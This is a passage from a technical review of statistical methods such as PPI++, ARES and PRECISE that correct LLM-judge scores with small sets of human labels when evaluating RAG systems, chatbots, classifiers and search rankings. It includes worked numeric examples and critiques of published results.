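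The baseline was also unreliable for ranking systems this close together. With 150 labels per system, sampling error alone would reverse the order about three times in ten for two systems with success rates near 80% and 2.5 points apart. ARES ranked the systems better with fewer labels because its judges could grade many more outputs from each system and made similar errors on all nine.

The judges' accuracy gives a rough estimate of the gain in effective sample size, which the paper does not report. If 80% of items deserve a pass and errors split evenly between false passes and false fails, accuracies of 83% for context relevance and 88% for answer relevance correspond to a ρ² of about 0.23 and 0.39. Even with the best λ, the judges could then save at most 23% and 39% of the labels, respectively.

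### Tests on real answers

For faithfulness, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used AIS, a benchmark in which people marked whether generated answers were attributable to a source passage. They used 200 human labels for each of two datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Judge accuracy | True share faithful | ARES estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW (dialogue) | 707 | 62.5% | 0.458 | 0.478 |
| CNN/DM (news) | 510 | 84.0% | 0.859 | 0.835 |

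Both estimates are within 2.5 points of the truth, but the judge probably contributed little to this. With plain PPI and evenly split errors, these accuracies imply a standard error of about 4.7 points for WoW and 3.2 for CNN/DM, compared with 3.5 and 2.5 from the 200 human labels alone. Plain PPI would not be more precise than the labels alone on either dataset under any other split of the errors. A tuned λ would have prevented this loss of precision.

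The test on working systems is more informative than the mock one. It covered nine combinations of three retrievers and three language models, plus an older RAG model from Facebook. These ten systems answered questions from NQ, WoW and FEVER, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the benchmark's answer. ARES's τ averaged 0.91 for context relevance and at least 0.97 for answer relevance, compared with 0.76 and 0.84 for RAGAS. Adding PPI to the judges raised τ in three of the six rankings and left it unchanged in the other three.

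The 95% intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, and they contained the true value more than 95% of the time. One labelled set therefore worked well for all ten systems. The systems answered the same kinds of question, using one retrieved passage per question, which may have led the judge to make similar errors on all of them.

The judges also ranked systems well on some datasets they had not been trained on. One trained on FEVER graded answer relevance on NQ with only 22.6% accuracy, but ranked the mock systems with a τ of 0.83. The paper credits PPI for such results, but applying the same correction to every system would not have changed the ranking. More likely, the judge's errors were spread evenly across the mock systems.

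The judges ranked systems poorly after larger changes. One trained on NQ reached a τ of 0.33 on questions in other languages, 0.28 on finding code and 0.38 on extracting entities. A ranking with a τ in this range puts only about two in three pairs in the right order, compared with one in two by guessing. A team working in another language or on code would have to train new judges from its own passages and examples.

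Independent tests of the full pipeline are hard to find. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) uses ARES as a baseline, but runs it as prompts for Qwen-72B, a large general model, without the trained judges, and does not test the correction. On the middle of its three reported scores, ARES got 0.928, RAGAS 0.922 and another tool, RAG-Checker, 0.936. The older tools scored nearly the same when they used the same large model, so ARES's big lead in 2023 may be largely due to the weak model RAGAS used then. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes ARES's reliance on annotated data as an obstacle to scaling, but does not test it.

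### When one labelled set serves several systems

The 78% saving comes from sharing a labelled set across systems, which is also the weakest part of the design. The software encourages this sharing, since ARES's *RAG Evaluation Starter Guide* shows one setting that takes a list of systems' outputs and another that takes a single file of human labels.

Under plain PPI, sharing human labels across systems is safe only if the judge's average error is the same on every system. Equal error rates are not enough, because the average error also depends on how many good and bad outputs a system produces. The package's example corrects a mock system with a 60% success rate using labels from one with 50%. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good triples and 30% of bad ones from both systems. It then passes 60% of triples from the 50% system, an overestimate of ten points, and 66% from the 60% system, an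 overestimate of six. Subtracting ten from 66 gives 56%, which is four points too low. The corrected scores still rank the systems correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to six.

If the judge's error rates differ between systems, the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers from each of two RAG systems for faithfulness. System A mostly quotes its passages and is faithful 80% of the time. System B paraphrases fluently and is faithful 75% of the time, and its invented details are harder for the judge to catch.

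- For A, the judge passes 720 of the 800 faithful answers and 40 of the 200 unfaithful ones, or 76% in all.
- For B, it passes 720 of the 750 faithful answers and 100 of the 250 unfaithful ones, or 82% in all.

The judge underrates A by four points and overrates B by seven. Ignoring sampling error in the labels, the team would get these results:

| Scores used | System A | System B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
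| True rate | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| Judge alone | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| PPI, labels from A only | 80% | 86% | +6 |
| PPI, labels from B only | 69% | 75% | +6 |
| PPI, equal numbers from both, pooled | 74.5% | 80.5% | +6 |
| PPI, each system's own labels | 80% | 75% | −5 |

B scores six points higher in every version with a shared correction. The correction moves both scores by the same amount, so it cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. The human labels therefore don't affect the comparison, however many the team collects.

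A shared correction also makes the wrong conclusion look certain. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about 2 to 10 points, because it includes only the judge's sampling error. If the 300 labels were split evenly between the systems and each system had its own correction, the interval would run from roughly 14 points behind to 4 ahead, so the team could not yet tell which system is better.

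There is another way to share labels. Instead of the judge's average error, the team can estimate its two error rates and solve for the true success rate:

true rate = (judge's pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from the study of medical tests. The true-pass rate is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes. In the package's example, the correction gives exactly the true rate, (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60. But it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both systems. Applying A's rates to B gives (0.82 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 89%, which is further from the true 75% than PPI's 86%. Fiedler shows that any shared correction that recovers the true difference under equal error rates must divide by the same denominator, the true-pass rate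 minus the false-pass rate. This denominator is small for a poor judge, so dividing by it magnifies the effect of any mismatch in error rates between the systems.

Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with Mistral Large judging the reasoning of two smaller models. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The raw judge scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with Qwen's labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When the same total number of labels was split between the models, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval, 5.9 to 23.7, also excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises caution with any estimate when the judge can barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, as was the case with Gemma's.

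A judge's error rates also differ between successive versions of one product. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software problems, using test results as the truth. Estimates of the difference between versions based on raw judge scores were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's scores with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. ARES's additive correction would avoid this increase but leave the original error in place.

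Li found that judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. Upgrading the language model in a RAG system might likewise make its unfaithful answers more convincing to a judge. In a separate test on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored.

A team can check whether a shared correction holds by labelling a few outputs from each system. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a correction on one system and then test whether its average error on each other system is zero. If the check fails, the team either collects labels to recalibrate or declines to report a score for that system. They tried this on 4,961 chatbot prompts, using GPT-5 instead of human labellers. The correction held for a near-copy of the original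 system, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose scores it overstated by 0.31.

An error that large is easy to find, but smaller ones can reverse a close ranking. In the RAG example, applying A's correction to B produces an 11-point error, which a check with 50 labels from B would detect only about 60% of the time, even if the team knew A's correction exactly. Measuring the judge's bias on one system to within 2.5 points, the gap between neighbouring mock systems, would take about 750 labels. A small check can therefore justify sharing labels to weed out clearly worse systems. To choose between close ones, a team can run ARES on each system with its own labels, but it then loses the 78% reduction in labels.

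## Comparing models with a judge and a few human labels

Applying one model's correction to another can make a comparison between them inaccurate. Boyeau and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate correction for each model. Their method can estimate a score such as accuracy, or rank models from pairwise preferences, where a person or a judge picks the better of two answers.

### Estimating each model's accuracy

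When each test item has one right answer, a single human label is enough to grade every model on that item. If a person labels a photo "spaniel", the team can check any number of image classifiers against that label. Comparing RAG systems takes more human labels because each system writes its own answer, and a person has to label each one.

The team marks each model's answers on the labelled items as right or wrong. For every item, labelled or not, a judge estimates the probability that the model's answer is right. PPI++ then combines the marks with the judge's estimates, with λ tuned to the data. A classifier can act as its own judge, because it assigns a probability to its top answer. Classifiers are often overconfident, but the correction removes the resulting bias.

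Boyeau and colleagues tested this on five ResNet image classifiers, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They revealed the correct labels for a small random sample, hid the rest, and repeated this 250 times. The effective sample size was about 50% larger than with the labels alone. With 10,000 labels the gain fell to 29%, and the typical error shrank from 0.38 to 0.32 percentage points. The gain should be smaller when people have already labelled a fifth of the images.

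The method works for any metric that is an average over items. Boyeau and colleagues also compared seven protein language models by how well their predictions correlated with laboratory measurements of a protein's mutations. Once the predictions and measurements are standardised, the correlation is the average of their products. Another protein model, VESPA, served as the judge by predicting the measurements.

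The gain was again about 50%, but only with a tuned λ; plain PPI did worse than the laboratory measurements alone. With 500 measurements, CARP, a mediocre judge, still increased the effective sample size by about 10%. When a judge's guesses did not correlate with the measurements, λ fell to zero and the method used only the measurements.

These results assume that the examples to label are chosen at random. In a further ImageNet test, Boyeau and colleagues deliberately favoured images that a classifier associated with one class. Their 90% intervals then contained the true accuracy only 50% of the time with 50 labels and 16% of the time with 500, because the extra labels made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the truth. Reweighting the labelled images to match the full set brought coverage back to 91–94%.

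### Ranking models from pairwise preferences

Many prompts have no single right answer, so evaluators ask which of two answers is better. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two chatbots, collects preferences of this kind. The Bradley–Terry model converts them into a strength, ζ, for each chatbot:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(ζ_A − ζ_B))

Only differences in strength matter, so one model's strength is set to 0. Two equally strong models each win half the time. A model that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of comparisons, and one that leads by 1 wins 73%.

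The usual way to estimate the strengths is to find the values that best predict the human choices. For each comparison, the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the strengths give to the actual winner, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. Boyeau and colleagues add the judge's choices to this loss:

corrected loss = mean of [ℓ(human choice) − λℓ(judge choice)] over the n labelled comparisons + λ × mean of ℓ(judge choice) over the N unlabelled comparisons

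The human term alone would give the usual estimate. The judge's term for the unlabelled comparisons shifts the estimated strengths towards the judge's preferences, and the subtracted term removes that shift, as measured on the labelled comparisons. The two judge terms cancel on average when the labelled sample is random, as in the formula for a mean.

With only two models, minimising this loss is the same as applying the PPI++ formula to B's win rate and converting the result into a strength. Suppose humans prefer B in 60% of 100 labelled comparisons, while the judge prefers B in 70% of the same comparisons and in 72% of 1,000 other comparisons. With λ = 0.5, B's corrected win rate is 0.60 + 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.70) = 0.61, which puts B ahead by about 0.45 in strength.

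With more models, the correction adjusts each one's wins and losses separately, so a judge's preference for one chatbot's style doesn't distort the ranking as it can under a shared correction. But each model gets fewer human labels. If a team labels 200 comparisons among 20 models, each model appears in only about 20 of them.

### The savings for rankings

The headline result of the 2024 preprint of *AutoEval Done Right* was an effective sample size up to 50% larger in experiments with GPT-4 as the judge. The test used 3,355 comparisons among six language models, each labeled with a human preference and a GPT-4 preference. The 50% gain was the best result for a single model's win rate. The gain was 20–25% for the Bradley–Terry strengths, which determine the ranking. A 50% gain means that the same precision requires 33% fewer human labels, and a 20–25% gain means 17–20% fewer.

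Boyeau and colleagues dropped the 50% claim from the abstract of the version published at ICML 2025. They also replaced the GPT-4 test with a larger one, using about 16,000 Chatbot Arena preferences among 20 models. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a smaller and newer model. The gain was again 20–25%, and ranged from 20% to 35% across the other judges they tried. The 95% intervals for the strengths contained the true values 95% of the time.

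Other work has found similar savings. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) describes a correction whose savings a team can predict from its data. The correction reduced the number of human annotations needed by up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf judge and up to 24.8% with a fine-tuned one. Boyeau and colleagues reported gains of 20–35% in effective sample size, which amount to 17–26% fewer labels. Better judges may not increase these savings much, because people often disagree about which answer is better.

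### When two models count as tied

To rank models, Boyeau and colleagues gave each one a confidence interval and treated models with overlapping intervals as tied. They used 90% intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval to allow for the number of models. Each interval's confidence level is then 98% with five models and 99.5% with 20.

They then measured how well the estimated ranks correlated with the ranks computed from all the data. PPI++ improved this correlation in all three experiments. For the protein models, with 1,000 measurements, PPI++ gave a correlation about five times as high as using the measurements alone.

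A fivefold improvement in the ranking is consistent with a 50% gain in effective sample size, because the tie rule can magnify small gains. If every interval overlaps, all the models share one rank and the ranking contains no information. A 50% gain narrows the intervals by 18%, which can separate several models at once. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how far apart the models are.

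The rule is also stricter than necessary for choosing between two models. If their estimates are independent and equally precise, the intervals separate only when the gap is about 41% larger than a direct test of the difference would need for significance at the same level. When the models answer the same items, their errors tend to be positively correlated, which gives a direct test an even greater advantage. A team that only needs to know whether B beats A is better off estimating the difference directly.

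### Approving a model with a finite-sample guarantee

The intervals from PPI++ use an approximation that improves as the sample grows. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) offers a guarantee that holds for any number of labels. Its method, R-AutoEval+, is for choosing the cheapest model that meets a standard. It tests whether a model's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below a set limit, and it keeps the chance of approving a model that fails the standard to at most, say, 10%.

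The test works like a series of bets:

1. It starts with a stake of 1.
2. For each human-labelled item, it computes a corrected loss from the human label, the judge's label and the judge's verdicts on a few unlabelled items.
3. It bets that this loss will be below the limit. The stake grows if the loss is lower and shrinks if it is higher.
4. It approves the model if the stake reaches 10.

If the model's true average loss is above the limit, the bets lose money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. This bound holds even for small samples.

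The method also needs a value for λ, which sets how much it relies on the judge. It divides the initial stake among ten values of λ from 0 to 1 and runs a separate series of bets for each. The values that work best earn the most and come to make up most of the total. In a simulated example, the weight settled around λ = 0.9 for a judge with 99% accuracy, 0.5 for one with 90%, and 0 for one with 70%.

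Because the stake is spread, the best λ starts with only a tenth of the money, so in the worst case the bets using that λ must multiply their share by 100 instead of 10. This extra factor of ten is fixed, so it matters less when a team demands stronger evidence. Park and colleagues prove that R-AutoEval+ needs no more human labels, on average, than human-only testing or plain PPI, but only when the permitted error rate is low enough.

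R-AutoEval+ was tested on compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which store the model's weights with fewer bits, to find the smallest version that lost no more than 10% of its performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge, and 100 to 300 items had real labels. When the judge was accurate, R-AutoEval+ chose smaller models than human-only testing or plain PPI did. When the judge itself was compressed to about 4 bits per weight, R-AutoEval+ did about as well as human-only testing.

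The correction affected which model a team would deploy. In a run with 150 labels, choosing a model by the judge's raw scores could exceed the 10% limit, and the excess grew as the judge got worse. Choosing by the raw average of the human labels could also exceed the limit, because that average doesn't account for sampling error.

Park and colleagues also used R-AutoEval+ with 200 labelled items to search 25 prompts for the shortest one that met an accuracy target. Testing 25 candidates raises the risk of a false approval, so they set the allowed chance of wrongly approving each prompt at 0.4% instead of 10%, which meant that a stake of 1 had to grow to 250. R-AutoEval+ still found shorter prompts than the other two methods. They report that the method also worked for choosing how much reasoning to let a model do, in a test added to the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper.

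### When the judge is better on some items than others

A judge may be reliable on factual questions and poor on open-ended ones. A single λ is then a compromise between the two. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the items into groups, or strata, before anyone labels them. Humans label a random sample from each stratum, and PPI++ estimates the strata's averages with a separate λ for each. The final estimate weights each average by the stratum's share of all items.

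The simplest design gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. In large samples, this is never less precise than ordinary PPI++. Giving more labels to strata where human and judge scores differ unpredictably can improve precision further. The ideal number of labels for a stratum is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of Y − λF. Since that standard deviation is unknown before labelling, Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's stated confidence. Poor confidence scores make the final estimate less precise, but its intervals remain valid in large samples.

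They tested the method on summaries (Seahorse), answers with supporting documents (AttributedQA) and galaxy images. They grouped items into ten strata by the judge's score. The table gives the largest improvements they report, with the equivalent gain in effective sample size.

| Dataset | Narrower than human labels alone: PPI++ | Narrower than human labels alone: stratified PPI | Gain in effective sample size |
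|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 10% | 20% | from 23% to 56% |
| AttributedQA | 20% | 30% | from 56% to 104% |
| Galaxy | 25% | 35% | from 78% to 137% |

Fisch and colleagues also say that 300 human labels combined with the judge gave about the same precision on Seahorse as 600 human labels alone. That does not fit the 20% figure, which would make 300 labels with the judge equivalent to about 470 without it.

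Their human-only baseline was an ordinary random sample, so the gains combine the effects of stratifying and correcting. In the chatbot example, the judge passed 82% of the answers, so a team could stratify by drawing 82 of its 100 labelled answers from those the judge passed and 18 from those it failed. The weighted average of the human labels would then have an effective sample size of about 153, the same as PPI++. That gain would come from stratifying alone, because no correction is possible within a group whose answers all have the same judge score.

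In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much correction adds to stratification, using newer judges from Mistral and Qwen. They used three sets of human preferences, with 648 to 2,870 comparisons each, and AttributedQA, where 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions. A quarter of the items had visible human labels. With the items sorted into ten strata by judge score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00–5.27%. Correction helped more with fewer strata because the judge's scores still varied within each one.

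For a team that has not yet collected its labels, this favours sorting the items into groups by judge score, labelling a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and taking the weighted average of the human labels. This procedure is simple and doesn't require estimating λ. If the labels already exist, the team can't choose the sample this way, and PPI++ is the more natural option.

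Estimating each system's score more precisely does not always improve the ranking, as Liu and colleagues also found, because a ranking depends on the errors in the differences between scores. Suppose two systems' scores each have a standard error of 4 points. If humans label both systems' answers to the same questions and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 4 points. A method that reduces each system's standard error to 3.6 points but picks different questions for each would raise the standard error of the difference to about 5.1. A team comparing systems should stratify the questions once, not separately for each system.

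### When there are very few labels

Most tests of PPI have used at least 50 human labels, and usually more than 200. Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that with very few labels, PPI++ can be less accurate than using the human labels alone. This happens because λ is essentially the slope of a regression of human scores on judge scores, and that slope is unstable when estimated from few data points.

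Suppose a team labels ten answers. The judge passes eight, and humans pass seven of those eight and neither of the other two. The slope is 7/8 − 0/2, or 0.88. If a human had passed one of the two answers that the judge failed, the slope would be 7/8 − 1/2, or 0.38, so changing one label would more than halve the judge's influence.

Eyre and Madras propose two remedies. One is ridge regression, which adds a penalty α to the denominator of the slope:

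λ = Cov(Y, F) / (Var(F) + α)

The penalty pulls λ towards zero, so a chance pattern in a few labels has less effect. In the ten-answer example, a penalty of 0.04 would reduce the two slopes to 0.70 and 0.30. The team chooses α by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the slope on some of the labels and checks it on the others. The other remedy replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which suits pass/fail labels better because it stays between 0 and 1.

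Both methods were tested on estimating how often language models refuse to answer, using more than 50,000 prompts and answers with human annotations. Each trial used 1,000 unlabelled answers and a small labelled sample, with 350 trials at each sample size. Further tests used scientific datasets, including one on deforestation in the Amazon. Both methods gave less variable estimates than PPI++ when labels were scarce, and on the scientific data their estimates were as good as or better than those from human labels alone.

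Existing software may already provide some of this protection. The PPI++ package limits λ to between 0 and 1 and uses a slightly smaller estimate of the covariance, which both tend to keep λ down. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. This lowered squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% with stratification.

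### Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive raters

The methods so far take the number of human labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many to buy when both kinds of rating cost money. The cheap rater scores every item, and the expensive one scores a random share of them. Let V be the variance of the expensive rater's scores and E the average squared difference between the two raters. The best share is:

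share = √[(cheap cost / expensive cost) × E / (V − E)]

In the chatbot example, V is 0.206 and E is 0.15, because the judge and the humans disagree on 15 of 100 answers. If a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's verdict, humans should label about 16% of the answers, which makes the evaluation about 18% cheaper than a human-only one of equal precision. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, humans should label about 5%, and the saving is 24%. Even a free judge would save at most 27%, because the formula assumes λ = 1. The weaker judge disagreed with humans on 29 answers, which makes its E larger than V, so the team should send every answer to a human.

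The rule can also vary by item. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a policy that makes an item's chance of going to the expensive rater proportional to the size of the cheap rater's expected error. The most uncertain items always go to the expensive rater. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each measured error by the item's chance of selection.

They used this policy to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons. It reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. However, both raters were AI models. The expensive one was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model they trained to predict those verdicts. The result is therefore weak evidence of savings on human labels, since one model can learn to imitate another more easily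 than it can predict people's preferences.

On AttributedQA, where the expensive ratings came from people, the savings were smaller. Selecting items by the judge's uncertainty worked only slightly better than random selection, because the uncertainty scores varied little and were often wrong. Selecting items with perfect knowledge of the judge's errors would have worked much better on several datasets.

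Liu and colleagues also found that targeted labelling was often no better than a simpler design. On AttributedQA, the active method RobustASI beat its own random-selection control for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the proportional stratified average for only four. In some datasets, giving fewer labels to the groups where the judge seemed confident increased the error, because human scores in those groups varied more than the judge's confidence suggested.

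To set the best share, a team also needs to know E and V. In the test with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues took these values from comparisons of other models. For teams without similar data, they suggest buying expensive ratings for the first 200 items to estimate the values. But 100 expensive ratings are enough to estimate a win rate with a typical error of five points, so at that precision those first 200 would cost more than the whole evaluation. The method makes more sense for a team that wants a more precise estimate or evaluates similar models repeatedly.

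## Evaluating search results and rankings

The quality of search results depends on the whole list a search engine returns, but people and LLM judges usually label one query–document pair at a time, marking whether the document is relevant to the query. A team therefore has to combine these labels into a score for each query before it can correct the judge.

### From pairs to a score for the list

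The simplest score is precision at K, the share of the top K results that are relevant. Suppose a shopper searches for "red cotton kurti" (a kurti is a tunic), and the top four results are a red cotton kurti, a red silk kurti, another red cotton kurti and a phone case. If a person marks only the first and third as relevant, precision at 4 is 2/4, or 0.5. The system's score is the average over many queries.

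Precision ignores the order of the top K results. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) divides the relevance of the result at rank r by log₂(r + 1), so the first result counts in full and the third counts half. Both metrics are weighted sums of the relevance of individual results, a property that Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) used to apply PPI to rankings in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* They computed the metric for each query twice, once from human labels and once from the judge's, and entered the two values as Y and F in the usual formula. Here n is the number of labelled queries, not labelled query-result pairs.

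### How PRECISE corrects precision at K

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applies the same idea to precision at K, using the judge's confidence as well as its verdicts. The judge marks each product as relevant or irrelevant and picks one of six phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". Each phrase corresponds to a number between 0.5 and 1, which gives a probability that the product is relevant. PPI++ then combines each query's expected precision with the human labels.

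PRECISE computes the expected precision by going through every possible combination of relevant and irrelevant results among the top K. Only these results affect the metric, so there are 2^K combinations (16 for K = 4 and 1,024 for K = 10), instead of the astronomically large number for a whole catalogue of millions of products. The method multiplies the individual probabilities to get the probability of each combination, then averages the precision over all combinations, weighted by these probabilities.

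The calculation is even shorter for precision at K, because the expected share of relevant results is the average of the K probabilities. If the judge gives the four products in the example probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1, the expected precision is 2.5/4, or 0.625. The human score was 0.5, so the human-minus-judge difference for this query is −0.125. The shortcut also holds when the relevance of one result depends on that of another. The longer calculation is useful for metrics that are not weighted sums, such as whether the list contains any relevant result.

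In PRECISE, Divekar and Majumder adjust the judge's probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the human labels. They fit it on the same labelled set that supplies the correction, so the adjusted probabilities match the human labels on average by construction, and with λ = 1 the measured bias on that set is zero. Fitting the curve, like tuning the prompt, requires labels separate from those used for the correction.

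### Results on public shopping queries

The public test used ESCI, a set of difficult Amazon shopping queries with human relevance labels. Divekar and Majumder kept the US queries and the products labelled "Exact" or "Irrelevant". They dropped the substitutes and complements, which probably made the task easier for the judges because those were the ambiguous products. The true precision at 4 was 89.7%. Divekar and Majumder repeatedly drew 30 labelled queries and combined them with a judge's scores on 60,000 others. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their standard errors and costs.

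| Judge | Standard error (points) | Gain in effective sample size | Labelled queries saved | Cost per 1,000 judged queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human labels alone) | 4.45 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 62% | 38% | about $16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 33% | 25% | about $1.30 |
| Jina Turbo, a small ranking model | 4.26 | 9% | 8% | under $0.10 |

The saving for Sonnet is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives its standard error with 60,000 judged queries as 4.45, which would mean no gain. That table also gives 3.45 with 300 judged queries and 3.67 with 3,000, although judging more queries should not make the estimate less precise. The sampling distributions came from only 50 labelled samples, so each standard error is uncertain by about 10%, too little to explain the gap between 3.50 and 4.45. Three of the four figures for Sonnet imply a saving of 32–40%,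 so about a third is plausible.

Fifty samples are also too few to compare the methods' biases. The reported bias was 1.04 points for human labels alone, 0.70 with Sonnet and 0.29 with Haiku. The average of a random human-labelled sample is unbiased, so the 1.04 is probably noise, and the differences between the three figures are no larger than that. The corrections did reduce bias compared with the uncorrected judge, whose scores were clearly off target.

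The human-only result also shows why the sample size has to be the number of queries. Thirty queries with four products each give 120 pair labels. If these were independent, the standard error would be about 2.8 points instead of 4.45. Results for the same query tend to be good or bad together, so the 120 labels gave only as much precision as about 47 independent ones. A team that treated every pair as independent would report an interval almost 40% too narrow.

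### Choosing between three versions of a shop's search

The commercial test came from an Amazon shopping application in India, where many customers type Hindi words in Latin script. The team tested whether rewriting queries with a language model would improve the search results. Version 1 translated queries and corrected errors, and Version 2 also preserved local terms such as "kurti". Domain experts labelled results for 100 queries in about two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results for another 8,400. The "100 human labels" therefore refer to 100 queries, which could involve up to 1,200 query-result pairs because each of the three systems returned four results per query.

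The table shows precision at 4 when partly relevant products count as irrelevant. Divekar and Majumder anonymised the figures by changing the baseline, so only the differences are meaningful.

| Method | Original search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, yes/no verdicts | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Human labels alone | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| PRECISE, λ = 0.95 | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

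On this measure, Version 2 was slightly ahead in the judge's uncorrected results, but Version 1 was ahead after the correction. The company then ran an A/B test, which showed customers different versions at random. Daily sales rose by 4.07% with Version 1 and 1.74% with Version 2, and the company deployed Version 1.

The results on the other measures are less clear. The paper reports precision at 1, 2 and 4 under both a strict and a loose definition of relevance, which gives six comparisons between the two versions. Version 2 scored higher in all six using the raw judge. Using the corrected estimates, each version scored higher in three, and the gap never exceeded 0.9 points. Version 1 scored higher in all six using the human labels alone, so the team would have made the same choice without the judge, and with more consistent evidence.

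Divekar and Majumder report no confidence intervals for these gaps. If the standard error for Sonnet on ESCI shrank with the square root of the sample size, going from 30 labelled queries to 100 would bring it to about 1.9 points for each system, twice the largest gap between the versions. The paper is also inconsistent about the offline estimates, stating in one place that they correctly predicted Version 1 would win and in another that Version 2 initially looked better offline. The A/B test supports the choice of Version 1 but is weak evidence for the method, because a random guess would have had a one-in-two chance of picking the better version.

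The 100 labelled queries may not have been a random sample. For the original search, the corrected estimate is 5.8 points below the human-only estimate. With λ at 0.95, this implies that the judge scored the labelled queries about six points higher than the unlabelled ones. If scores vary between queries as much as they did on ESCI, that gap is about 2.5 standard errors, larger than random sampling would usually produce.

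The June 2026 paper *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* is a short version of PRECISE by Divekar, with the same data and no new experiment. It reports the results for Sonnet and Haiku on ESCI, with 30 labelled and 60,000 judged queries, and the commercial test, with 100 labelled and 8,400 judged queries. Its headline result is a 21% reduction in standard error, from 4.45 to 3.50. It omits the conflicting figure and does not report coverage.

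The published figures do not support the short paper's explanation that the raw judge could not tell the commercial variants apart because its upward bias inflated all their scores similarly. A bias common to all three systems would cancel out when their scores are compared, and the raw judge scored both new versions at least two points above the original at K = 4. The bias was also not always upward. The judge was prompted to accept partial matches, so it overrated results by the strict definition, but it underrated them by the loose one.

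### Whether the intervals are reliable

Oosterhuis and colleagues measured coverage. They estimated the DCG of the top ten results from BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, on two public collections, TREC-DL and Robust04. The judge was Flan-UL2, an open model from 2023. They repeated each test 500 times with different labelled queries.

Plain PPI reached 95% coverage with fewer than 20 labelled queries on TREC-DL and fewer than 40 on Robust04. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the human-labelled queries, needed at least 40 on TREC-DL and were still slightly below 95% coverage with 100 on Robust04. PPI's intervals were about as wide as the bootstrap ones on Robust04 but wider on TREC-DL, which probably explains part of its better coverage there. PPI was therefore more reliable with few labels, but no more precise. Plain PPI also fixes λ, the weight given to the judge's labels, at 1,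 which gave a mediocre judge too much influence.

A second method, conformal risk control, gave narrower intervals. It makes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of each judge label, then uses the labelled queries to set the gap between them. It reached 95% coverage with fewer than 30 labelled queries on TREC-DL and fewer than 50 on Robust04. Unlike PPI, it can also give an interval for a single query, which helps a team find the queries where the judge is least reliable.

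### When the judge favours one system's results

As in the RAG example, a judge can reverse a comparison if its errors differ between systems, and high accuracy does not rule this out. If a judge grades 95% of each system's results correctly but all its errors on one system are false passes, it overrates that system by five points. Query rewriting gained less than that in the commercial test by most of the estimates above.

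A language-model judge can easily overrate search results that a language model also ranked. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared language-model rankers with a "perfect" ranking that sorted the same candidate passages by their human labels. They scored both with NDCG, which rescales DCG to run from 0 to 1. On the TREC-DL 2019 queries, the perfect ranking scored 0.892 with human labels, and the best language-model ranker scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, their scores were 0.864 and 0.947, and all seven language-model rankers scored above the perfect ranking.

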